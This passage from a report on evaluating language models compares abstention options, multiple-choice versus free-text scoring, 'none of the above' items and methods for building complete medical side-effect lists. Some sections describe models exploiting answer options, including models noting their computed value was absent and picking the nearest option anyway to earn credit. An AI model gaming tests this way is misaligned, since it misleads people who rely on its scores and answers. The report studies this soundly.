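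An escape option can also cause omissions, as "N/A" did for some models under an enforced minimum. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on true-or-false logic questions that all had a definite answer. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Adding "Unknown" made little difference on most questions that already had four options.

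When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose that word almost as often. One answer described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

Ling and colleagues argue that the models could have answered many of these questions, since the models got about 66% of them right without the third option. However, guessing would score 50%, so if the models either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it for only about a third of the questions. The option therefore removed many lucky guesses as well as some answers the models knew. The models chose "Unknown" much more often when it was correct, and larger models overused it less.

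A yes-or-no field with "unknown" added resembles these questions, so it may carry the same risk. In Vera Zúñiga's test, Qwen3.5-9B marked 17% of the documented negative findings as unknown. This did little harm because the program could then ask the clinician, but software that only stored the answers would have lost those findings.

In *ClinDet-Bench*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) tested both errors on medical scores. Eight models had to decide whether a patient met a threshold, did not meet it, or had a record that made this impossible to determine. One score for stroke risk has a threshold of 2 points, and a previous stroke counts for 2, so a patient who has had a stroke meets the threshold even if the rest of the record is blank.

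The table gives the percentage of correct answers when some information was missing. The figures are new averages of the eight models' published scores, and each score is based on at most about 30 cases.

| Prompt | Enough information to decide | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 88 | 45 |
| Reason first | 90 | 56 |
| Reason first, and decline if uncertain | 86 | 65 |

The models were usually right when they had enough information, but they often gave a verdict even when they didn't. With the prompt that only asked them to reason first, 82% of all errors came from assuming a plausible value for something missing from the record. This resembles inventing a value for a required field, although these models had the option to report missing evidence.

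Watanabe and colleagues conclude that reducing premature verdicts inevitably leads to more unnecessary refusals to decide. On average, encouraging models to decline raised scores by about nine points where information was insufficient and lowered them by about four where it was sufficient, which suggests that the tradeoff can still be worthwhile. Results varied by model, and Llama 4 Maverick gained 13 points in the first case but lost 19 in the second.

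Training a model to use an escape option can also make it overuse that option. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) added examples of declining to answer to small models' training data. Some of the models then chose an escape option, when offered one, on up to 95% of science questions, although it was never correct. Without the option, they answered as accurately as the original model.

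A second check can also cause omissions. In *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews* (2026), a model often extracted information correctly, but a later verification step emptied the field. This mostly affected information that did not appear in a single continuous passage. Strict rules about quotations can therefore reduce inventions but increase omissions.

### More precise alternatives to a plain "yes"

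"Unknown" also needs a clear definition. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) used three differently worded prompts to extract information from hospital discharge summaries. For 17 kinds of information, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-nano had to choose "yes", "no" or "not_documented". "No" meant the summary explicitly ruled the item out, and "not_documented" meant the summary did not mention it.

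Most disagreements between the prompts were over these last two values, and they largely disappeared when Murin combined the two. The study had no answer key, so it measured consistency and could not show which prompt was right. Developers who only want to know which findings are present can combine the values and avoid much of the inconsistency, but those who need the distinction should give examples of both.

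A model may report something in the input that only resembles what the user wants. One programmer gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the files of a software project one at a time and asked for every API definition, meaning code that sets up a way for other programs to send requests. The model also listed files that only tested or used such code, even when instructed not to.

The programmer then returned to a simple prompt and added a field for the type of entry, with the choices "definition", "test", "usage", "documentation" and "other". Keeping only the definitions left exactly the right files. The additional categories gave the model a correct label for the near misses. An "insufficient evidence" option would not have done this, because those files did contain related code. This was one person's experience with one project, but the method is easy to try wherever a model pads its lists with related items.

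## Multiple-choice and free-text answers to the same questions

A multiple-choice question gives the model a closed vocabulary, usually of four or five terms, from which it must choose exactly one. Many published scores for language models come from such questions because a program can mark a letter instantly. However, most users' requests take other forms. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) cites a study of shared ChatGPT conversations in which only 7.2% of requests resembled multiple-choice questions. A model's multiple-choice score may therefore be a poor guide to its reliability when it has no options to choose from.

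### How options help

The simplest way multiple-choice options raise a model's score is by letting it guess. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses the rest at random from four options. A quarter of its guesses are right, so it scores 70%. The standard correction for a score p on questions with k options is (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), which gives 60% here.

This correction assumes that the model guesses blindly. If it can first rule out two wrong options, half of its guesses are right, so it scores 80% and the corrected figure is still 73%. A model can also work backwards from the options, for instance by putting each listed number into an equation to see which one fits, or it can calculate a wrong value and pick the nearest option.

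Raman and colleagues gave 27 models questions from 15 collections, with and without answer options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they could reason with the options in view, and correcting for random guessing did not eliminate the gap for most models. Picking the nearest option explained only about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right with options and wrong without them. The options also contained clues, since Qwen3-32B scored 13 percentage points above chance when it saw them without the question. Some of the gap may come from strict marking, though, because the program that checked the free-text answers could reject nearly correct ones.

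#### Calculations in environmental science

Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, accounted for both guessing and near misses. They used two formats for 670 problems in atmospheric science. In one, the model chose from four answers and returned a letter. In the other, it had no options and wrote a short program, which the researchers ran to get the answer.

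The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The researchers corrected the multiple-choice scores for guessing and accepted any computed answer within 20% of the right one.

| Model | With options | With options, corrected | Computed | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5 | 92.7 | 61.9 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.5 | 84.7 | 55.7 | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1 | 84.1 | 45.8 | 38.3 |
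| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 73.5 | 53.0 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.3 | 51.1 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 57.0 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 20.8 |

Some of the remaining gap came from errors in the answer key. The researchers found faults in 19 of the 67 templates used to generate the problems. Removing those templates raised the computed scores by 6 to 18 points but the multiple-choice scores by only 2 to 6, because a model can still pick the option that a faulty key marks as correct. The gap then shrank to between 12 and 27 points.

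The models' answers suggest that much of the rest came from matching wrong values to the nearest option. When a model's free-text answer was far off, it often computed the same wrong value in the multiple-choice format and then chose the option closest to it. In the clearest cases, it wrote that its value was not on the list and chose an option anyway. It thus received credit for a calculation that would have misled anyone who asked only for the number.

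Two other differences between the formats also contributed. Some problems asked for several quantities, and a model could earn full credit by choosing the right letter even if its program got one of them wrong. The free-text format also required the model to write a program. This matters mainly for the weakest models, because on a different set of problems, models that could code scored within about three points of their usual result when they answered in prose.

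### When the options do not fit the answer

Options can also lower a score, especially if none of them matches what the model would otherwise have written. This became an issue in the debate over whether chatbots can tell people how urgently they need medical care. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. Their prompt told the model not to ask questions and to choose one of four answers:

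- **A:** monitor the problem at home.
- **B:** see a doctor in the next few weeks.
- **C:** see a doctor within 24–48 hours.
- **D:** go to the emergency department now.

The 51.6% is 33 of 64 answers. All 64 were to variants of four cases, and 28 of the 33 concerned asthma. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) wrote their own asthma emergency and gave it to each of five models 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models recommended emergency care in all 75 of their free-text answers, but in only 10 of their 75 multiple-choice answers. The other two models, both Claude, were right every time in both formats.

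#### Shuffling the four answers

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, May 2026) examined this effect in three small open models. It used 60 cases based on those of Ramaswamy and colleagues, rewritten as a patient might describe them. Both formats used the same description, and the multiple-choice prompt added only the four answers and an instruction to reply with a letter. Two language models converted the free-text answers to the same scale.

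Gemma 3 4B scored lower with multiple choice than with free text, at 55.0% correct compared with 71.7%. The larger Gemma 3 12B scored higher with multiple choice, at 81.7% compared with 71.7%. Qwen3-8B also scored higher with multiple choice, by 6.7 points, but with 60 cases, that difference could be due to chance.

In 14 cases, Gemma 4B was right only in free text, and in all 14 its multiple-choice answer was B when the right answer was C. It might have favoured the letter B, or the second place in the list, whatever the text beside it. To test this, the researchers repeated every case with all 23 other ways of assigning the letters to the four recommendations. A model that favours a letter would keep choosing it instead of choosing the same recommendation under its new letter.

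The models mostly chose options by their text. They chose the same recommendation as before in 64% to 83% of the shuffled prompts and repeated their original letter no more often than chance. Yet shuffling raised Gemma 4B's average accuracy to 69.8%, almost its free-text score. Its poor result therefore depended on which letter was originally paired with which recommendation, even though the model had no general preference for B. Shuffling changed the other two models' scores by less than three points, so the pairing does not explain why they did better with options.

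Most disagreements between formats were small. The three models together answered 35 cases correctly in only one format, and in 29 of those the two answers differed by one level of urgency. One level can still matter a great deal to a patient, since it may separate an appointment in two days from an immediate trip to hospital.

The researchers also looked for the source of the effect inside the models. A simple classifier could identify emergencies from the models' internal activity while they read the case, almost equally well in both formats. It was less accurate for all three models when it used their activity just before they answered. The researchers think that the format mainly affects how a model turns its reading of the case into an answer. These results support that explanation less than they appear to, because the models read the case before the list of options, so their activity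 up to that point had to be nearly identical in both formats. The later decline was also about as large in free text as in multiple choice.

#### The same cases with larger models

In a second experiment, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and their colleagues gave all 60 original cases to six larger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied the wording of the case and the format of the answer separately. The last column covers only the four emergencies that the 51.6% figure is based on.

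| Wording of the case | Answer | Correct, all cases (%) | Too little urgency, emergencies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8 | 16.7 |
| Original | Free text | 80.6 | 35.4 |
| Patient's own style | Letter | 84.4 | 20.8 |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 78.7 | 50.0 |

Here free text scored worse, the opposite of the asthma test. The four-letter scale was again part of the reason. For the four emergencies written in the patient's own style, every free-text answer counted as not urgent enough was scored as C, but much of the advice was to be seen the same day, which falls between C and D. In one case, a possible diabetic emergency without any test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The language models that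 scored the answers had to judge the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they often chose C. When the six models had to answer the same message with a letter, they all chose D every time.

About 60% of all free-text answers in the patient's style made the urgency depend on something the model did not know. A doctor read two of the answers to the emergencies, considered them safe, and agreed that C was appropriate. Two answers are too few to show that the advice was generally safe. The models also wrote a new answer for each format, so the experiment cannot separate a change in their advice from a change in how the scale recorded it.

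### "None of the above"

A "none of the above" option lets a model reject a list that lacks the right answer, much as an escape option lets it leave a form field blank. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (March 2025) tested 28 models on suitable questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. They made two new versions of each question, one in which "None of the above" replaced the correct option and so became the right answer, and another in which it replaced a wrong option.

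Average accuracy was 73.8% on the original questions, 67.4% when "None of the above" was a wrong answer and 35.0% when it was the correct answer. Even DeepSeek-V3, which did best, fell from 90.8% to 65.7%.

People also find questions harder when "none of the above" is the right answer. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% on such questions. The students' score fell by about a third and the models' by just over half, but they took different tests, so the two drops are only loosely comparable.

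The models' drop was more than three times as large in business ethics as in college mathematics. A model can calculate the answer to a mathematics question first and then see that it is not among the options, but in ethics it is more likely to compare the options with one another, and one will always look best even if the correct answer is missing.

Part of the drop also reflects a tendency to avoid choosing "none". Training Llama 3 8B on examples raised its accuracy from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none" was right, but lowered it from 64.1% to 54.7% when "none" was wrong. The training seems to have made the model more likely to pick "none" but not much better at identifying when it was right.

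*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) found similar losses in newer models after replacing the correct option with "none of the answers is correct". Qwen3.5-122B, the best of 21 models, fell from 88.3% to 52.8% on the same questions from the final exam for medical graduates.

MediPhi, a small medical model, rose from 33.5% to 61.0% on the Polish exam when "none" was the right answer to every altered question. The researchers found that it chose "none" too often in Polish, so the gain did not reflect better medical knowledge. On the English version, its score fell from 63.5% to 20.1%. A model that always chose "none" would have scored 100% on the altered questions, so a fair test must also include questions where "none" is wrong.

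How often a model selects "none of the above" also depends on the wrong choices in the list. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) removed every correct choice from lists and added "none of the above". Models selected it 93% to 100% of the time when the wrong choices were drawn at random from elsewhere in the data, but only 7% to 37% of the time on lists from the European Court of Human Rights that kept their original wrong choices. A test with obviously wrong options would therefore greatly overestimate how often a model selects "none of the above" when a real list lacks the right answer.

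### Using a score from one format to predict the other

A correct choice is weak evidence that the model could have produced the answer itself. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) tested five closed models on the same questions about long recordings, in multiple-choice and free-text form. Of the answer pairs, 21% were right in both formats, 15% were wrong in both, 19% were right only with options and 6% were right only in free text. The other 39% had partly correct free-text answers. Excluding these, about half of the correct choices came with a correct free-text answer. The options sometimes led models to choose wrongly when they could answer correctly without them. On one question, all five models gave the right answer in free text, but four chose a more dramatic wrong option.

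The gap between multiple-choice and free-text accuracy varies too much to correct for with one fixed adjustment. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), removing the options from graduate-level science questions lowered the average accuracy of 11 models from 66% to 51%. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six chatbots answered 150 questions about the news, and their accuracy fell by about 11% to 22% without options, depending on the chatbot. The gap was larger in the environmental calculations, and in the triage cases some models did better with options while others did better without them.

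Chatbots' rankings may change less between formats than their scores do. In the news study, largely the same chatbots did better in both formats. But in *EduArt* (2026), an art history test, no model kept the same rank across all seven question formats. Each format had different questions, so some of that variation may come from the content of the questions.

Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance if the model reasoned before the options appeared. This method suits tests that need automatic marking, but it is harder to use with reasoning models, which can reason again after the options appear.

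It is safest to test a model in the answer format that people will use. If patients will read its advice as prose, the test should judge the prose, including any conditions, and let the model ask questions. If software will read one of four codes, the test should use the same codes, order and wording, and include cases that none of the codes fits.

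## Ways to get a complete list without a fixed count

Leaving the count out of a prompt removes one cause of padding, but the model can still omit items. In free-form generation, even GPT-5.3 omitted about 40% of the side effects of breast radiotherapy. Several procedures are meant to recover missing items without telling the model how many to find.

### Judging each term separately

A prompt with a closed vocabulary usually instructs the model to pick the terms that apply. It could instead require an answer for every term, such as "fatigue: yes" or "hypothyroidism: no". A program can then check that no answer is missing, whereas a list of picked terms doesn't show whether the model rejected an absent term or skipped it.

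*Exploring Limitations of LLM Capabilities with Multi-Problem Evaluation* (Wang, Kodner and Rambow, 2025) compared these formats on six classification tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic. Seven models labelled texts one at a time or in batches. They also selected, from numbered batches, the numbers of the texts that belonged under each label.

Labelling texts in a batch was nearly as accurate as labelling them individually, at 72.3% compared with 75.5%. Selecting the numbers of matching texts was 12.1 points less accurate than batch labelling when one prompt covered all the labels, and 32.0 points less when each label had its own prompt. Part of the larger gap comes from the scoring, because a text counted as correct only if the model selected it under the right label and no other. A model that handled a text correctly in 85% of prompts would get it right in both of two independent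 prompts only 72% of the time.

When the researchers replaced each text with its correct label, the models only had to select numbers, and GPT-4 and two other models made almost no mistakes. They had difficulty when they had to classify the texts and select numbers at once.

These models are old, and the gap may be smaller for newer ones. GPT-4 almost closed the gap by labelling the texts before selecting from them, scoring 81.8% compared with 81.9% for batch labelling. On one task, adding two worked examples made selection more accurate than labelling. A prompt that asks for the names of side effects is also easier to follow than one that asks for line numbers. Separate verdicts may therefore add little accuracy with a strong model, though they still show which items it rejected.

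Research on checking medical notes gives more direct evidence about omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of notes from consultation transcripts. One note in each pair was clean, and the other had a fact removed, added or altered. A model scored each note against the transcript, using eight versions of an ordinary checking prompt. It gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs with an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with an omitted fact, where guessing would give 50%.

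The model detected omissions better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether the note contained each one. This procedure flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the clean ones, compared with 8.3% and 6.5% for the best ordinary scoring prompt. Fox and colleagues attribute about a third of the improvement to having a list of facts and the rest to judging each fact separately.

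When given the same steps in a single prompt, the model flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, along with 6.2% of the clean ones, for about a tenth of the cost. This prompt's advantage over the ordinary prompts may come partly from reasoning, which they did not allow.

Judging every term in a vocabulary misses any item that the vocabulary lacks. It is also impractical for a catalogue as large as SNOMED CT, where a search program would first have to shorten the list and might remove the right code.

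### Dividing the subject into parts

When there is no closed vocabulary, a prompt writer can divide the subject into parts and have the model list the items in each. Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, used this idea in a method called EVE (Extraction–Validation–Enumeration). They tested it on 100 patents for technical systems, where the task was to find every control action that could be unsafe.

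1. Separate prompts ask for all the components of one type, such as sensors, or actuators, which carry out physical actions.
2. Further prompts check each component against the patent and merge different names for the same one.
3. A program goes through every combination of sensor, controller, actuator and type of unsafe action, and the model describes each combination.

The program determines when the last step is complete, so the model can't stop early. Four models described an average of 111 hazards per patent with the program and 4 without it.

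Those figures are counts of unverified hazards, and much of the increase comes from multiplication. A system with three sensors, two controllers, three actuators and four types of unsafe action has 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 72 combinations. If the model misses one sensor, the program leaves out 24 of them, and if the model invents one, the program adds 24 false combinations.

A request for a list of side effects could be split into separate prompts for organs such as the skin, lungs and heart. This would make the model consider each organ, but it could omit an effect that fits none of the categories, such as fatigue. Each prompt would also have to allow an empty answer so that it doesn't require at least one effect.

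### Asking several times and merging the answers

A second attempt may find items that the first one missed. Chen and Fleming also tested this by asking for each type of component in up to four differently worded prompts and merging the answers. The last column, calculated for this report, shows the recall they would have reached if each prompt had missed components independently of the others.

| Prompts merged | Precision | Recall | Recall if misses were independent |
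|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The second prompt helped about as much as expected if the prompts' omissions were independent, but the third and fourth helped much less. Some components were probably hard to find however the prompt was worded, and repeated prompting does little to find those.

Precision fell because wrong entries accumulated along with correct ones. Many of the wrong entries were different names for the same component, such as "front radar" and "obstacle detection sensor". Asking a model whether two names meant the same thing worked poorly unless the model was also shown how the patent used them.

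The researchers then had the model check each candidate up to four times and kept those with at least half the votes. Four checks raised precision to 0.74 but lowered recall from 0.92 to 0.81, removing about 12% of the true components the model had found. A single check removed about 20%. The full procedure still had higher precision and recall than a single prompt, but fifty candidates would need 200 checks. Chen and Fleming suggest two extraction prompts and two checks as a compromise that needs fewer model calls.

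Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026), in *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, tested repeated attempts on 302 published medical cases. Each attempt could list up to seven diagnoses, and the reference list typically had eight. Averaged over four models and several settings, merging five attempts raised recall from about 0.20 to 0.33. Scoring required an exact match between medical codes and gave no credit for reasonable diagnoses outside the reference list.

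A less precise setup had higher recall after merging than the most precise one. GLM-4.7, with reasoning on and a low temperature, had the highest precision per attempt, at 0.27, and a merged recall of 0.29. Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning off and a higher temperature, had a precision of only 0.20 but a merged recall of 0.36. A higher temperature makes a model choose less probable tokens more often, and raising it from 0.6 to 1.2 improved the merged result in 38 of 40 comparisons across five kinds of task.

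Another approach is to show the model its earlier answers and ask for different ones. For diagnoses, this lowered merged recall by an average of 7.9% compared with independent attempts, and it helped in only one of eight setups. The request for something different may have pushed the models towards unlikely diagnoses. But when the task was to search for evidence, the approach helped in all eight setups.

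A model may also repeat items that are already in its prompt. In *Attention Overflow*, Sileo (2024) gave models shuffled lists with one item missing and asked for the missing item. Leading models from mid-2024 began to suggest items already on the list once it reached about 100 entries. Llama-3-8B did better when asked whether a given item was on the list, with about 75% accuracy on lists of fewer than 1,024 numbers.

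Newer models may cope with longer lists, but a program can remove exact repeats either way. Repeats still waste attempts, and wasted attempts become more common as the list grows. When new attempts stop adding items, the model has probably run out of suggestions, but the list may still be incomplete.

### Answering freely and matching the terms afterwards

The model can also answer in its own words, and a program can then match each answer to the official vocabulary. Unlike selecting from a list, this can reveal items missing from the vocabulary.

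In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) used this method to build fictional patient records from medical exam questions. The model Kimi 2.5 named the diagnoses in each question and suggested codes from ICD-10-CM, the American disease classification. A program then tried the steps in the table below in order, and the table gives the percentage of 53,746 diagnoses that ended at each step.

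| Result | Diagnoses (%) |
|---|---|
| The suggested code exists and hospitals can bill for it | 83.2 |
| The diagnosis has the same wording as an official description | 0.2 |
| The diagnosis closely resembles an official description | 4.3 |
| Nothing matches, so the program keeps the suggested code and flags it | 7.3 |
| The diagnosis has no code | 5.0 |

Park and colleagues check every suggested code before accepting it, but the first check establishes only that the code exists, so a real code for the wrong disease would pass. That was the more common error when Born and colleagues had models write SNOMED CT codes from memory. Comparing the official description of every suggested code with the diagnosis would catch more of these errors.

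For SNOMED CT, Park and colleagues discarded the model's codes and matched its names to concepts instead. Their program looked for identical wording, then for close matches, and finally for the concept with the most similar meaning. It found a concept for 88.0% of diagnoses and 97.5% of findings, such as symptoms and test results, but these figures don't measure whether the matches were right. A program that accepts the nearest concept can replace a correct answer that has no good equivalent with a concept that doesn't apply.

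A low match rate can be harmless. Only 28.9% of laboratory findings matched a code in LOINC, a catalogue of tests, but many of the others were conclusions, such as "anion-gap metabolic acidosis", rather than tests. Leaving such entries unmatched is better than forcing them into the nearest category. However, matching cannot recover items the model never mentioned, so this method depends on the model's recall.

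### Letting the length depend on uncertainty

A list can also grow or shrink with the model's uncertainty. The stopping rule based on the costs of errors does this, but it needs calibrated probabilities. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the cut-off from past cases and works even if the model's scores are poorly calibrated. One version for lists has four steps:

1. The model scores every term in the vocabulary for n past patients whose true side effects are known.
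2. For each patient, a program records the lowest score that any true side effect received. A cut-off no higher than this would have included all of them.
3. The program sorts these n scores from lowest to highest. To allow a probability a of an incomplete list, it takes the score in position a × (n + 1), rounded down, as the cut-off.
4. For a new patient, the list includes every term that scores at least as high as the cut-off.

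With 99 past patients and a 10% allowance, the cut-off is the tenth-lowest score. If the new patient comes from the same population, their lowest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the cut-off in ten of them, so the list is complete at least 90% of the time.

The guarantee does not limit the number of wrong entries. If the model gives true and false terms similar scores, the cut-off may be so low that the list includes nearly the whole vocabulary, as in the select-all baseline. The guarantee also holds only on average over patients, so lists for an unusual treatment could be incomplete far more often. It fails if the new patients differ from the old ones, and it covers only side effects that are in both the vocabulary and the answer key.

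A small sample limits how strict the guarantee can be. The radiotherapy experiment had 21 past patients, so the lowest cut-off this method can set gives a guarantee of 21/22, or about 95%.

### What reviewers notice

All these procedures leave some errors for a person to find. *One note in three* (2026) cites an audit of two commercial products that draft medical notes from conversations. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

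People do not seem to overlook omissions much more often than other errors. In a study by Biro and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. A clinician's final review could therefore miss most errors of both kinds, although reviewing a message is a different task from reviewing a list.

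Reviewers can look for omissions by checking specific candidates. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians each reviewed ten possible omissions from each of 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 omissions per summary, and both confirmed 2.84. When another model-based method chose the candidates, those averages were 3.32 and 0.68. The clinicians often disagreed about whether a missing fact belonged in the summary, so a hospital should decide what a complete list must include before it measures omissions.

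### An example: drafting a radiotherapy consent list

The proposed procedure below combines several of these methods. Researchers have tested the parts separately, mostly on other tasks, but apparently no one has tested them together.

Suppose a woman is about to have radiotherapy after an operation on her left breast. Her record states that she has not had breast reconstruction, but does not mention whether the treatment will include her lymph nodes.

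**1. Clinicians supply the vocabulary.** They start with the 31 terms that Seah and colleagues used. The hospital should compare these terms with other consent forms, but in this example nobody has yet noticed that shoulder stiffness is missing from the list.

**2. The model judges every term.** It answers "yes", "no" or "unclear" for each of the 31 and gives a reason, quoting the record if the answer depends on this patient. Every field is required, with "unclear" as the escape option. The prompt does not state how many answers should be "yes". Some of the answers might be:

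| Term | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation dermatitis | Yes | Radiotherapy to the breast can inflame the skin |
| Pericarditis | Yes | The treatment is on the left side, near the heart |
| Compromised cosmetic result of reconstruction | No | The patient has not had reconstruction |
| Hypothyroidism | Unclear | The treatment might include lymph nodes near the thyroid |
| Lymphedema | No | The record does not mention treatment of the lymph nodes |

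The last verdict is wrong because the model treated missing information as a "no". A program checks that all 31 verdicts are present and that every quotation occurs in the record, but it would not detect this error.

**3. The model answers again without the vocabulary.** The model gets two independent requests to list side effects in each part of the body and in the body as a whole, with "none" allowed as an answer. Together, the answers include "tiredness", "swollen arm", "stiff shoulder" and "cystitis". A program with a list of approved synonyms matches "tiredness" to fatigue and "swollen arm" to lymphedema. It flags lymphedema because the earlier verdict was "no". It puts "stiff shoulder" and "cystitis" in a separate box for effects outside the vocabulary instead of forcing them into the nearest term.

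**4. A clinician reviews everything, including the rejected terms.** The treatment plan shows whether hypothyroidism applies. The clinician restores lymphedema, accepts shoulder stiffness and rejects cystitis as misapplied. The final list can be any length. The hospital adds shoulder stiffness to its vocabulary for future patients.

Reading the "no" verdicts takes little time and could prevent several omissions. In the earlier experiment, GPT-5.3 rejected seven terms for a patient with 25 true side effects, and about three of those seven were true. A clinician who saw only the selected terms would have to remember those three unaided.

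| Step | Errors it should catch | Errors it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' vocabulary | Invented items and inconsistent names | Effects that the clinicians left out |
| Verdict on every term | Terms that the model would have skipped | Wrong verdicts |
| Automatic checks | Missing verdicts and made-up quotations | Real quotations that do not support the verdict |
| Two free-form requests | Gaps in the vocabulary and some wrong "no" verdicts | Effects that the model fails to recall both times |
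| Matching to the vocabulary | Repeats under different names | Synonyms that its list lacks or assigns to the wrong term |
| Clinician's review | Wrong verdicts and misapplied items | Effects that the clinician also overlooks |

The procedure needs three requests to the model for each patient, plus the clinician's time. A hospital should compare it with the simpler option of giving the clinician all 31 terms to cross out by hand. The model might save time by giving reasons and pointing out gaps in the record, but a clinician might accept a wrong "no" too readily. A trial could plant wrong "no" verdicts for serious effects such as pericarditis and count how many are still missing when the form reaches the patient.
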